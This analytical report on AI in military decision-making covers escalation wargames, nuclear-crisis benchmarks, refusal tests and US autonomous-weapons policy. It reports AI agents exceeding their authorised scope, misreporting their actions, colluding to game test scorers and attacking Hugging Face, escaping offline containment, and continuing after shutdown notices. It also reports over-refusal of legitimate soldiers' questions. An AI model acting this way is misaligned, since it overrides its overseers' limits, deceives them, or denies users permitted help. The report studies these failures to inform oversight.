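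All five models escalated early on, even in runs that began in peace, and none significantly de-escalated afterwards. In some runs the escalation score jumped by more than half in a day, with no predictable pattern. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. A raw version of GPT-4, without the training that makes a model follow instructions and avoid harm, chose nuclear actions about 7 per cent of the time. Its stated reason for one attack was "We have it! Let's use it."

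Those models are now obsolete, and the result depended heavily on the instructions. Elbaum and Panter repeated the peaceful scenario with one small model, Mistral-7B. When they told it to think about de-escalation before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent and it stopped using nuclear weapons. Lowering its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, cut the score by up to 48 per cent. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

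It is good that people without technical training can steer a model this easily. But if fewer than 50 extra words can more than halve its aggression, a badly worded request from a staff officer might increase it by as much. The experiment also didn't measure whether the countries still achieved their aims, so the less aggressive model may have been less effective.

### Nuclear crises with a deadline

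In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against each other as leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both models announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.

In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side reached tactical nuclear use, meaning attacks with smaller nuclear weapons on military targets. No model ever chose any of the eight concession options, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that randomly made some actions more extreme than the player intended.

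GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario set a time limit.

| GPT-5.2 in Payne's games | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games won against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Median of its highest escalation level (1,000 is all-out nuclear war) | 175 | 900 |
| Games in which it reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |

Four games and eight games are small samples, and Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so something else in those scenarios may explain part of the change. Still, the result should worry anyone testing software for the launcher mission, which also has a deadline. Testers who ran it only without a time limit might approve a system that seems cautious but becomes less so under the mission's deadline.

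Claude's announcements were also less reliable when more was at stake. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time. At middle levels, its actions went further than its announcements 70 per cent of the time. This shows that a model's honesty in minor matters may be a poor guide to what it does in serious ones. However, Claude was misleading an opponent, which is a normal part of strategy, and the games don't show that it would mislead its own commander.

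Payne's rules probably account for some of the aggression. The side that escalated further in a turn gained ground, and a side that lost enough ground lost the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, so refusing to concede may have been sensible play. They also played roles, including a leader with a high tolerance for risk and a taste for dramatic gestures. No humans played the same games, so we can't tell whether 95 per cent is unusually high for these rules.

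### The same question, five times

In a larger study from August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and asked eight models to choose from a fixed list of answers. They varied the country the model was advising and, in some versions, added sentences that raised the pressure. They asked each model every question five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

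In the crisis scenarios, the share of responses that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its responses, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation.

This rate is much lower than Payne's 95 per cent, partly because Payne counted whole games rather than single choices. An average game contained about 31 choices, two for each turn. If every choice carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include nuclear use at least once. A rate that looks tolerable for one piece of advice can therefore be alarming for a system that makes many decisions.

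The models were also inconsistent, with all five answers agreeing on only 43 per cent of the crisis questions. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time and set the temperature to 1. A lower temperature would probably produce more agreement, but a commander still couldn't foresee the model's answer to a new question. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues accept that such differences may be strategically appropriate, but their study design can't show whether they are.

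Simulations like these can show that a model is capable of some behaviour and that a deadline or a change of wording triggers it. Researchers can't infer from them how often it would happen in a real headquarters, where officers ask follow-up questions, reject bad advice and face the consequences.

### Finishing the task or staying within it

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), in the company's internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to do, without checking back for instructions. In some tests it also did not accurately report what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

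Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had improved at avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

OpenAI has not yet established the cause, but the two could plausibly be connected. Some of the things that stop an agent are faults it should work around, such as a broken link or a missing file, and others are limits that somebody set on purpose. Both keep the agent from finishing its task, so training that rewards it for getting past faults may also teach it to get past limits. In the launcher mission, low cloud over the road is an obstacle to work around, and the edge of the search area is a limit. An aircraft that gives up too easily turns back because of the cloud, while an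 overpersistent one finds a way round the cloud and then crosses the boundary too.

The press accounts don't include figures for how often GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its scope. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave three earlier OpenAI models simulated cybersecurity tasks and counted how often they carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software the target relies on. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, GPT-5.5 did so in none of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2 per cent.

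Astra sometimes carried on after the testers told it that anything they hadn't listed was out of bounds. In some runs it concluded that an action was out of scope but took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards and warned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

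Ambiguous or impossible tasks can't explain all such behaviour. In other AISI tests, covered in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, some prompts contained mistakes, but agents also exceeded their instructions in some runs where they could have completed the task as intended.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did real damage while being tested on cybersecurity tasks. About 1,200 agents, working in separate test environments, used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated, and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt summarised their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026).

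In the agents' recorded reasoning, the most common reason for joining the attack was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. The investigators rarely found agents that seemed motivated to deceive humans. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others. These findings fit the earlier argument that software can do harm in pursuit of a score without hating anyone or wanting to survive.

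It also supports the warning that machines working together can behave in ways that testing a single machine would not reveal. One agent decided that its task had no legitimate solution and posted the first message, and more than 50 others joined the board within a few hours. In a swarm, one aircraft's decision to treat a limit as an obstacle to get around could spread in a similar way.

The activity came mainly from an internal model that the investigators describe as highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5 per cent of it. The investigation covered the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. Its agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, so it can't show how far the company's controls were to blame.

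The Decoder reports that Anthropic has disclosed incidents similar to OpenAI's, and that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. These counts don't give a rate, because nobody has published how many agents ran without trouble.

Containment failed again on 20 September, when an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring raised the alarm after 15 minutes and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. The aircraft hunting the launcher could have finished their mission in that time. It is unclear whether the models that kept working after a shutdown notice in laboratory experiments did so out of overconfidence, as the off-switch game would suggest.

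### Do more capable models obey better?

AISI's figures count completed attacks, so they measure skill as well as willingness. The figures rise as OpenAI's models improve, but this may reflect greater skill rather than less obedience. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both attempted an attack in 40 per cent of runs, and Sol succeeded in 16 per cent of its attempts and Astra in 73 per cent, they would complete attacks in about 6 and 29 per cent of runs. Those rates are almost exactly what AISI found, yet the two models would be equally obedient.

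The zero for GPT-5.5 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because AISI used a smaller set of tests for that model. If there had been only 30 runs, a model that completed attacks as often as Sol would have had a 14 per cent chance of completing none.

When a newer model breaks its limits more often than an older one, the remedy depends on whether it tries more often or only succeeds more often, though a commander may not care which, since the damage is the same. If it tries more often, its developers need to change its training. If it only succeeds more often, the older model was disobedient too, and its incompetence was an unplanned safeguard.

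Other evidence points towards improvement. In Rivera and colleagues' peaceful scenario, violent but non-nuclear actions made up 2 per cent of GPT-3.5's choices and none of GPT-4's. The raw version of GPT-4 chose them almost 6 per cent of the time. It was the same basic model, so it was more aggressive because it hadn't been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, not because it was less able. GPT-6.1 Astra is also less lazy, which makes it more obedient, since a model that gives up halfway hasn't done what its user asked.

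More capable models also tend to be more accurate about the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of how language models handle military rules, reports average accuracy of 81.1 per cent for Mistral 7B, a small model, and 95.4 per cent for GPT-4o. Qwen 3 Next 80B is an exception, scoring only 82.4 per cent despite being much larger than Mistral 7B. Recognising a rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. GPT-6 Astra identified an action as out of scope and still took it.

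Recent evidence from OpenAI suggests that its models are getting better at one part of obedience, carrying out the task in an order, and worse at another, respecting the order's limits. Because this evidence comes from a handful of models by one developer, which differ in their training as well as their ability, it can't establish that greater capability causes disobedience, though it does undermine the hope that greater capability will fix it.

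### When models refuse soldiers' questions

A model can also disobey by refusing legitimate requests. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. The veterans aimed for realistic, common questions that a soldier might legitimately ask but a model might treat as unsafe.

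| Model | Questions answered | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 1.8% | 98.2% |

Most of the remaining responses were evasive or blank. The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so these rates do not apply to military questions in general. The researchers also work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and so benefits if civilian ones look unsuitable. In *ARMOR 2025*, the highest listed refusal rate was 1.7 per cent. DeepSeek R1 refused 1.3 per cent of its questions and 25.8 per cent of the veterans', so refusal rates depend heavily on which questions are chosen. Even rare refusals can matter, because *ARMOR 2025* found that they tend to concentrate in serious matters, such as when soldiers may open fire and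 how they must treat detainees.

Refusals are a poor guide to how cautious a model is. GPT-5.2 refused 95 per cent of the veterans' questions, but in Jensen and colleagues' study it gave valid answers to more than 99 per cent of the nuclear questions, including whether to use nuclear weapons. One likely explanation is that developers train models to withhold dangerous know-how, which isn't needed to answer a multiple-choice question about strategy. If so, refusals were not designed to prevent reckless advice, and a force could not rely on them to do so.

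FitzGerald and colleagues also found that adapting a model for military work didn't remove its refusals. EdgeRunner had built one of its models on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and the adapted model and the original each answered only 3 per cent of the questions. This gives some support to the worry that a supplier's choices can persist in a customer's system. When the researchers altered their model specifically to reduce refusals, it answered 69.5 per cent, but its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 per cent.

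The benchmark shows only a small drawback, but it doesn't measure the most important one. Its questions are all legitimate, so a model loses no marks for being willing to help plan a massacre. FitzGerald and colleagues want closed military models to reach "zero refusals", which would conflict with any duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. A better test would mix legitimate requests with criminal ones and report how often the model wrongly refuses and how often it wrongly complies. It should also check for changes in other behaviour, since Rivera and colleagues' raw model was far more violent as well as less restrained in what it wrote. But that model lacked much more than refusals, so the result doesn't prove that removing refusals alone would make a model violent.

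### From civilian models to weapons

How much of this applies to a military system depends on how closely it resembles the models in the tests.

| Military system | Resemblance to the tested models | Problems most likely to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory software built on a language model | Close, and sometimes the same model | Inconsistent answers, sensitivity to wording, refusals |
| Agents that plan tasks and send instructions | Close, with access to military tools | Exceeding scope, inaccurate reports of what they did |
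| Aircraft that learned to search and attack by trial and error | Different software, but similar training by reward | Treating limits as obstacles |
| Radar-hunting drone with fixed rules | Very little | Almost none |

The second row matters more as armed forces connect language models to other systems, as in the Pentagon's network of AI agents. The third row resembles the military case in how the AI is trained. An aircraft can't create fake accounts or break into a company's computers, but if its developers reward it only for destroying launchers, its training gives it the same incentive to ignore a boundary.

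No armed force appears to have published measurements of how often its models exceed their scope, misreport their actions or refuse lawful requests. Military systems might do better than civilian ones, because a force can give them narrower tasks and fewer tools. They might also do worse, because an enemy will try to confuse them and because their makers may have removed some of their safety training.

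A force could learn a lot about its own software from tests modelled on these. For the launcher mission, it could run the same simulation with and without the 18:00 deadline, and place the launcher just outside the search area so that the aircraft can succeed only by breaking the rules. It should count every attempt to cross the boundary, including failed ones, because a later version may be good enough to succeed.

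## How does the conflict grow as autonomy increases?

As a system decides more for itself and goes longer between human checks, more of its desired properties conflict. Some autonomous weapons act alone for a few seconds at a time, while software that planned a whole campaign might act alone for a day or more. Even thorough tests of the launcher software would cover only four aircraft for a couple of hours.

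### From a gun to a campaign

| System | What people can foresee | Time between human checks | Where the conflicts begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles | What it will fire at and where, but not when | Seconds | Speed against interruptibility |
| Loitering munition searching a set area | The area and the kind of target, but not which target | Half an hour to a few hours | The letter of the order against its intent |
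| Group of aircraft choosing its own tactics | The mission and its limits, but not the method | Hours | Adaptability against predictability |
| Agent that plans and assigns tasks across a campaign | The aims, but not the missions | Perhaps a day | Capability against every form of control |

An automated gun follows fixed rules, so its crew know almost everything about how it will behave before they switch it on. It is useful because it reacts faster than they can. For the same reason, they may be unable to stop a mistaken shot, though they can still stop the next one.

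The user of a Harpy drone chooses the area it searches but not which radar it attacks. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, Scharre (2016) says the drone can fly for over two and a half hours and warns that it may be impossible to recall in flight. If the enemy sets up a clinic beside the radar during that time, the drone will follow the letter of its order and attack. A better sensor might detect the clinic, but the drone would then need a way to decide how to respond, which would make its behavior harder to predict.

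When aircraft choose their own tactics, greater capability can lead them to cause harm. Suppose two of the four launcher aircraft fly low over a village to draw the enemy's fire while the other two approach from behind, a tactic that a less capable group would never have thought of. It breaks no limit in the order and may be an excellent tactic, but it brings anti-aircraft fire down on the village.

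For the campaign agent, the launcher mission would be one task among many. If it were told to keep supplies moving for a week, it would decide that the launcher mattered, which aircraft to send and where they could fire. In the original mission, a commander drew the boundary and knew about the friendly patrol on the other side. When the agent draws it, a commander who reads a daily summary may see only that the convoys are arriving.

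Stopping the agent is also harder than recalling an aircraft. If the commander switches it off at noon, the drones it sent out that morning still have their orders. An abrupt stop could also strand troops at a river crossing without the cover the agent was arranging. And if the agent chooses its actions to maximize a score for the whole campaign, it loses the points from every remaining task when it is stopped, so it has more to gain by avoiding a stop than the launcher aircraft did.

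### Counting the surprises

A simple measure gives a sense of how fast these problems grow:

unforeseen situations between checks = units × decisions an hour × hours × chance that a decision is unforeseen

A decision counts as unforeseen if it responds to a situation the commander had not considered. In the table, every decision has a 1 per cent chance of being unforeseen. All the figures are illustrative.

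| System | Units | Decisions an hour by each unit | Time between checks | Unforeseen situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun | 1 | 60 | 30 seconds | 0.005 |
| Loitering munition | 1 | 2 | 30 minutes | 0.01 |
| Group of aircraft | 4 | 10 | 2 hours | 0.8 |
| Campaign agent | 100 | 20 | 24 hours | 480 |

The munition's commander can expect one surprise in 100 flights. With the four aircraft, more than half of missions will include at least one. The campaign agent and its units meet one every three minutes, so a commander who checks on them once a day cannot realistically have anticipated all these situations.

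Better systems may lower the last term in the formula, the chance of an unforeseen decision. But that chance would have to fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 4.8 million to bring the campaign's total down to the munition's 0.01. Armed forces are also likely to give a better system more units and more time, which would push the total back up.

More frequent checks also help. Checking the campaign every half hour would cut the surprises between checks from 480 to 10. But the 100 units would make 1,000 decisions in that half hour, so one officer reviewing them all before the next check would have 1.8 seconds for each.

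The measure counts surprises without weighting them by the harm they do. Most would be trivial, such as a detour around a flooded road. The last term is also the hardest to estimate because testing is limited.

### Damage before anyone regains control

In his report, Scharre divides the risk of using an autonomous system into the probability that it stops doing what its operator intended and the damage it can do before someone corrects it or it stops by itself. He calls that damage the system's *damage potential*. For a weapon, it depends on how destructive each attack is, how quickly one follows another, how much ammunition the weapon carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to intervene.

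He compares four weapons that attack radars, two real and two hypothetical, and supposes that all four use the same sensor and software. The software has a fault that makes it mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that a person has chosen, so it has little chance to find a wrong one. If it does, the operator can decline to launch another. A Harpy has hours to find a wrong target, but it can hit only one. A reusable drone that asks for approval before each shot might make one mistake before its operators notice the fault. Without the approval step, it can keep attacking wrong targets until it runs out of missiles. If ten such drones carry six missiles each, the fault could cause 60 wrong strikes, compared with ten from ten Harpies.

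People also need time to understand what has gone wrong. Scharre cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where the first failures and the automatic responses to them took 13 seconds. The operators needed two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open, because its indicator light had failed too. Someone supervising a campaign agent might see convoys running late for half a day before suspecting that the agent had misread a map.

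Even a sensible precaution can fail if people misunderstand the system. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003, the US Army kept its Patriots on standby so they could not fire automatically. According to Scharre, an operator then saw what looked like an incoming ballistic missile and brought his battery to "ready". The track was false, but the battery was in automatic firing mode, so it fired at once and killed an American pilot. Scharre still credits human control with limiting the harm, because operators halted the batteries after each shootdown. A fully autonomous Patriot could have repeated the first mistake whenever the same conditions arose.

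### One fault, many aircraft

A fault can do more damage when more systems share it. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed the fault, even though the line's location was well known.

Suppose 100 aircraft each have a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target. If their mistakes are independent, one aircraft on average attacks the wrong target, and the chance that five or more do so is about 1 in 290. If they all run the same software and one situation triggers the fault in all of them, the average is still one, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 attack the wrong target. A force can survive single mistakes and learn from them, but 100 at once might destroy a friendly brigade or start a war.

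Safeguards can also share a weakness. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off the outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators. In the launcher mission, if the aircraft rely on satellite navigation to locate the boundary, an enemy who jams both radio and satellite signals defeats the recall and the boundary together.

Larger fleets make the issue more pressing. ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's office for unmanned systems supplied forces in the Middle East with more than 1,300 one-way attack drones in 2026. The office uses what it calls modular software baselines, which speed up buying and updating. Common software has a safety benefit because a correction can reach every aircraft in a day, but a faulty update can spread just as fast. A force could run two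 different programs so that one fault disables only half the fleet, but it would have to test both.

### Machines reacting to machines

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. US regulators concluded that a program had carried out a large sale in 20 minutes, when it would normally have taken hours, and that high-speed trading programs had reacted to the sale and to one another. Other researchers dispute the details, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre concludes from the analyses that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

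He sees the same danger in opposing weapons, because neither side shows the other its software. Suppose two countries in a crisis both patrol a strait with armed autonomous aircraft. One side's aircraft respond to a radar lock by jamming the radar and closing in. The other side's aircraft fire if an approaching aircraft jams them, because they treat jamming as the start of an attack. Each rule seems defensible and might pass its own country's tests. If every reaction takes two seconds, the second side launches a missile four seconds after a routine radar lock, while the supervisors are still reading the first alert.

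Nobody can halt two armed forces the way a stock exchange halts trading, but each force could build a halt into its own software, for instance by requiring a human decision before its aircraft fire first.

Scharre's best example of the value of such a pause is from 26 September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought it absurd that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five, and reported a malfunction. He was right, since the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov had no better sensor than the computer, but he had a few minutes and could judge whether the warning made sense. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had passed it on as real.

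### The pressure to remove checks

A force may be reluctant to make its aircraft wait for a human decision if it expects enemy aircraft not to wait. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, predicted in 2016 that other countries would be less constrained and that the United States would be at "a fundamental disadvantage" if it didn't follow (quoted in a slide presentation by Scharre, 2018). General Paul Selva, the second most senior American officer, said a year later that he wanted to keep humans in decisions to kill.

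A small model shows when Kendall's worry justifies removing human checks. Two equally matched forces each win half of their engagements if both keep the checks or both remove them. If only one removes them, it wins 70 per cent. But removing them causes accidents among a force's own troops, which do as much harm as losing 10 engagements in 100. The table gives one force's wins out of 100, minus 10 for accidents if it has removed its checks.

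| | Rival keeps its checks | Rival removes its checks |
|---|---|---|
| Force keeps its checks | 50 | 30 |
| Force removes its checks | 60 | 40 |

A force gains 10 points by removing its checks, whatever its rival does. If both forces reason this way, each ends up with 40 points instead of the 50 it would have had if both had kept their checks. But if a force would lose more than 20 points to accidents, it does better to keep its checks even if the other doesn't. Much therefore depends on the advantage of speed and the harm from accidents, which are both hard to measure in peacetime. A force may not count accidents that kill another country's civilians.

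In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, Pete Hegseth told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board with power to waive requirements not set by statute, and he wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. At that pace, a newer model may arrive before testers have learned how the previous one behaves in a real headquarters.

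The Pentagon launched Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven leading projects, in June. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". They add that the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. Under the January strategy, its scope is everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the steps from finding a target to attacking it. So the network covers much the same work as the campaign agent, but people still make the decisions.

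Requiring a human to check every strike doesn't determine how much attention each strike gets. In an army demonstration, 20 people using Maven, the targeting software on which Agent Network builds, did work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some of that reduction in staff is surely harmless, because much staff work is copying coordinates and chasing replies. But some of the other 1,980 people would have noticed when a target looked wrong, and automation bias makes the remaining 20 less likely to notice.

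The agents themselves also need monitoring. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence security official who is not directly involved in Agent Network was enthusiastic about the opportunities from the department's wider use of agents. But the official said that tracking every agent's performance was a major challenge, and expected that governing them all would be nearly impossible. Meanwhile, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine anticipates AI that initiates actions while humans monitor it.

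Project Agincourt, which Hegseth created in September 2026 to prepare the new autonomous warfare command, applies the same urgency to weapons. The National Law Review gives 1 October 2027 as the target date and says some of the powers he wants for the command may need new legislation. By December, support for the command in Congress looked doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

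Under the project, the Pentagon will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat to choose which ones to expand, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in October that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper", in a letter quoted by MeriTalk. The principle is sound, within limits, because combat is the only test with a real enemy, and a weapon that works only in demonstrations would soon fail.

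The winner of such a contest depends on what is counted. Suppose one version of the launcher-hunting aircraft waits a minute for a human objection before firing. In 100 missions it destroys 86 launchers and makes one wrong strike. Another version fires at once, and in 100 missions it destroys 90 launchers and makes three wrong strikes. A contest that counts only destroyed launchers will pick the second version, even though nobody has decided that the check was worthless. Wrong strikes are also harder to count than successes, because a force may never learn who was in a lorry it hit.

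### Could more autonomy make weapons safer?

Some automation reduces error. The American C-RAM system, which defends bases against rockets, shells and mortar bombs, automatically sets a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft. Scharre judges that it does this more precisely and reliably than its operators could. A person still confirms each target and presses a button before the system fires, so the automation improves accuracy without removing the human check. Several targeting experts in the Bloomberg report also hope that more AI would catch mistakes, for example by comparing a proposed target with public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review.

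These examples add checks, but a harder claim is that removing the human can make a weapon safer. Scharre allows that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control. Suppose that in 10,000 attacks people make ten separate errors, each hitting one wrong target, while a machine fails only once. If the machine hits 20 wrong targets before anyone stops it, it does twice as much harm as the people, but if it can hit only five, it does half as much. So a force that wants the lower error rate also has to limit the damage from each failure, for instance by giving each aircraft fewer missiles, a smaller area or a shorter flight. Each limit takes away some of the endurance and reach that made the autonomous weapon attractive.

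Armed forces also have a selfish reason for caution. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* argues that militaries have an incentive to keep humans as a fail-safe because weapons could kill friendly troops faster than people can intervene. In the small model above, this danger is part of the harm from accidents, and a commander with soldiers near the target may well set that value above 20.

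This caution should be strongest for weapons that fight beside the force's own troops. It gives much less protection to civilians deep in enemy territory, where there are no friendly soldiers to hit. The caution may also fade as a system builds up a good record, even though a fault like the F-22s' doesn't show up in the record until it causes a failure. A force that is losing a war may also accept risks to its own troops that it would refuse in peacetime.

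## What do military policy and international talks require?

A force may become less cautious when a war goes badly, so it has good reason to settle its rules in peacetime. The United States has published unusually detailed rules, and diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade trying to agree on international ones.

### What the American directive requires

The main American policy document is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It bans no type of weapon and doesn't require a human in the loop. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a commentary on the 2012 version by the Washington think tank CSIS, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 version doesn't use it either.

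US policy requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. Nobody has defined "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgement depends on where the weapon operates. This is reasonable, since a ship's crew with five seconds to decide can't exercise the same judgement as a supervisor with a minute. But an officer could cite the phrase to justify removing a check, and a lawyer could cite it to justify keeping the same check.

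The requirements for testing and limits are firmer. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also complete its attacks within limits on time, area and other conditions that match what its commander and operator intend. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before continuing.

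This last rule settles one conflict between an order's wording and its intent. Suppose the launcher drives out of the set area at 17:50, when jamming has cut the link. The aircraft can't ask for permission to follow, so they have to break off, even if pursuing the launcher would save the convoy. In the argument for meaningful human command, the evacuation vehicle exceeded its limit when it couldn't reach its commander. A weapon that did the same would break the rule.

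The rule helps less when the weapon is within every measurable limit. If the convoy has turned back and the aircraft then detect the launcher inside the area before 18:00, they will break off the attack only if their software infers that the commander no longer needs it.

The directive also acknowledges that safety and capability can conflict. Its listed causes of failure include jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations, as well as ordinary malfunctions. But it defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, and says this doesn't mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. It gives no figure for an acceptable level, so the officials who approve each weapon have to decide what is acceptable.

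### Which weapons need approval?

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

Supervised weapons that defend ships, bases or uncrewed craft against incoming attacks don't need this review, as long as they select only equipment as targets. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need it either, so it matters how the aircraft that attack launchers are classified. If the commander has chosen one launcher from reconnaissance photographs, the manufacturer could argue that the aircraft are only semi-autonomous because an operator has selected an individual target. If the order covers any launcher of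 that model, this argument fails, because the directive doesn't accept a general class of target as an operator's selection.

Even when operators choose a single launcher, the aircraft have to identify it themselves after up to two hours of searching, and they might find another one first. The directive counts homing missiles that find their target after launch as semi-autonomous, but only if operators use tactics that make it likely the sensor will see only the chosen target. A long search over a wide area doesn't fit that description well. Reviewers would probably classify the aircraft as autonomous, but the classification shouldn't depend this much on how someone words the order.

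The directive requires a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, targets or expected surroundings change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. This could slow Hegseth's plan to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of release. But many of those models advise officers, and the directive doesn't apply to software that isn't part of a weapon system. It also exempts cyber capabilities and mines, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

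Outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the review. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the process for any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called for transparent reviews and limits on waivers, and noted that the directive doesn't bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. Just Security infers from the directive that American forces are not currently authorised to use fully autonomous weapons offensively, but notes that the department has never directly confirmed this.

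### The power to switch a system off

The directive incorporates five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. One, "governable," requires designers to build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to include "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

The principle is mainly about interruptibility, and it covers only part of it. Aircraft that attack the launcher after the convoy has turned back are doing exactly what their designers intended, so the principle doesn't clearly apply. It also leaves open whether a human has to do the disengaging, so a force could argue that a timer that shuts the aircraft down at 18:00 is enough. The directive goes further for weapons with a human on the loop, which it defines as weapons whose operators can step in and end an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable.

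The directive does not directly address a machine that avoids being switched off. The closest rule requires testers to show, before a weapon enters service, that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is part of corrigibility, but a weapon could pass the test and still have learned to choose routes where it cannot receive a recall order. Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior", which might reveal this behaviour if they thought to vary the radio coverage.

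### From rules to practice

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's work on responsible AI. The directive depends on this work because it requires AI in weapons to follow the department's plan for responsible AI. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026. The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and the working council meant to coordinate the effort didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

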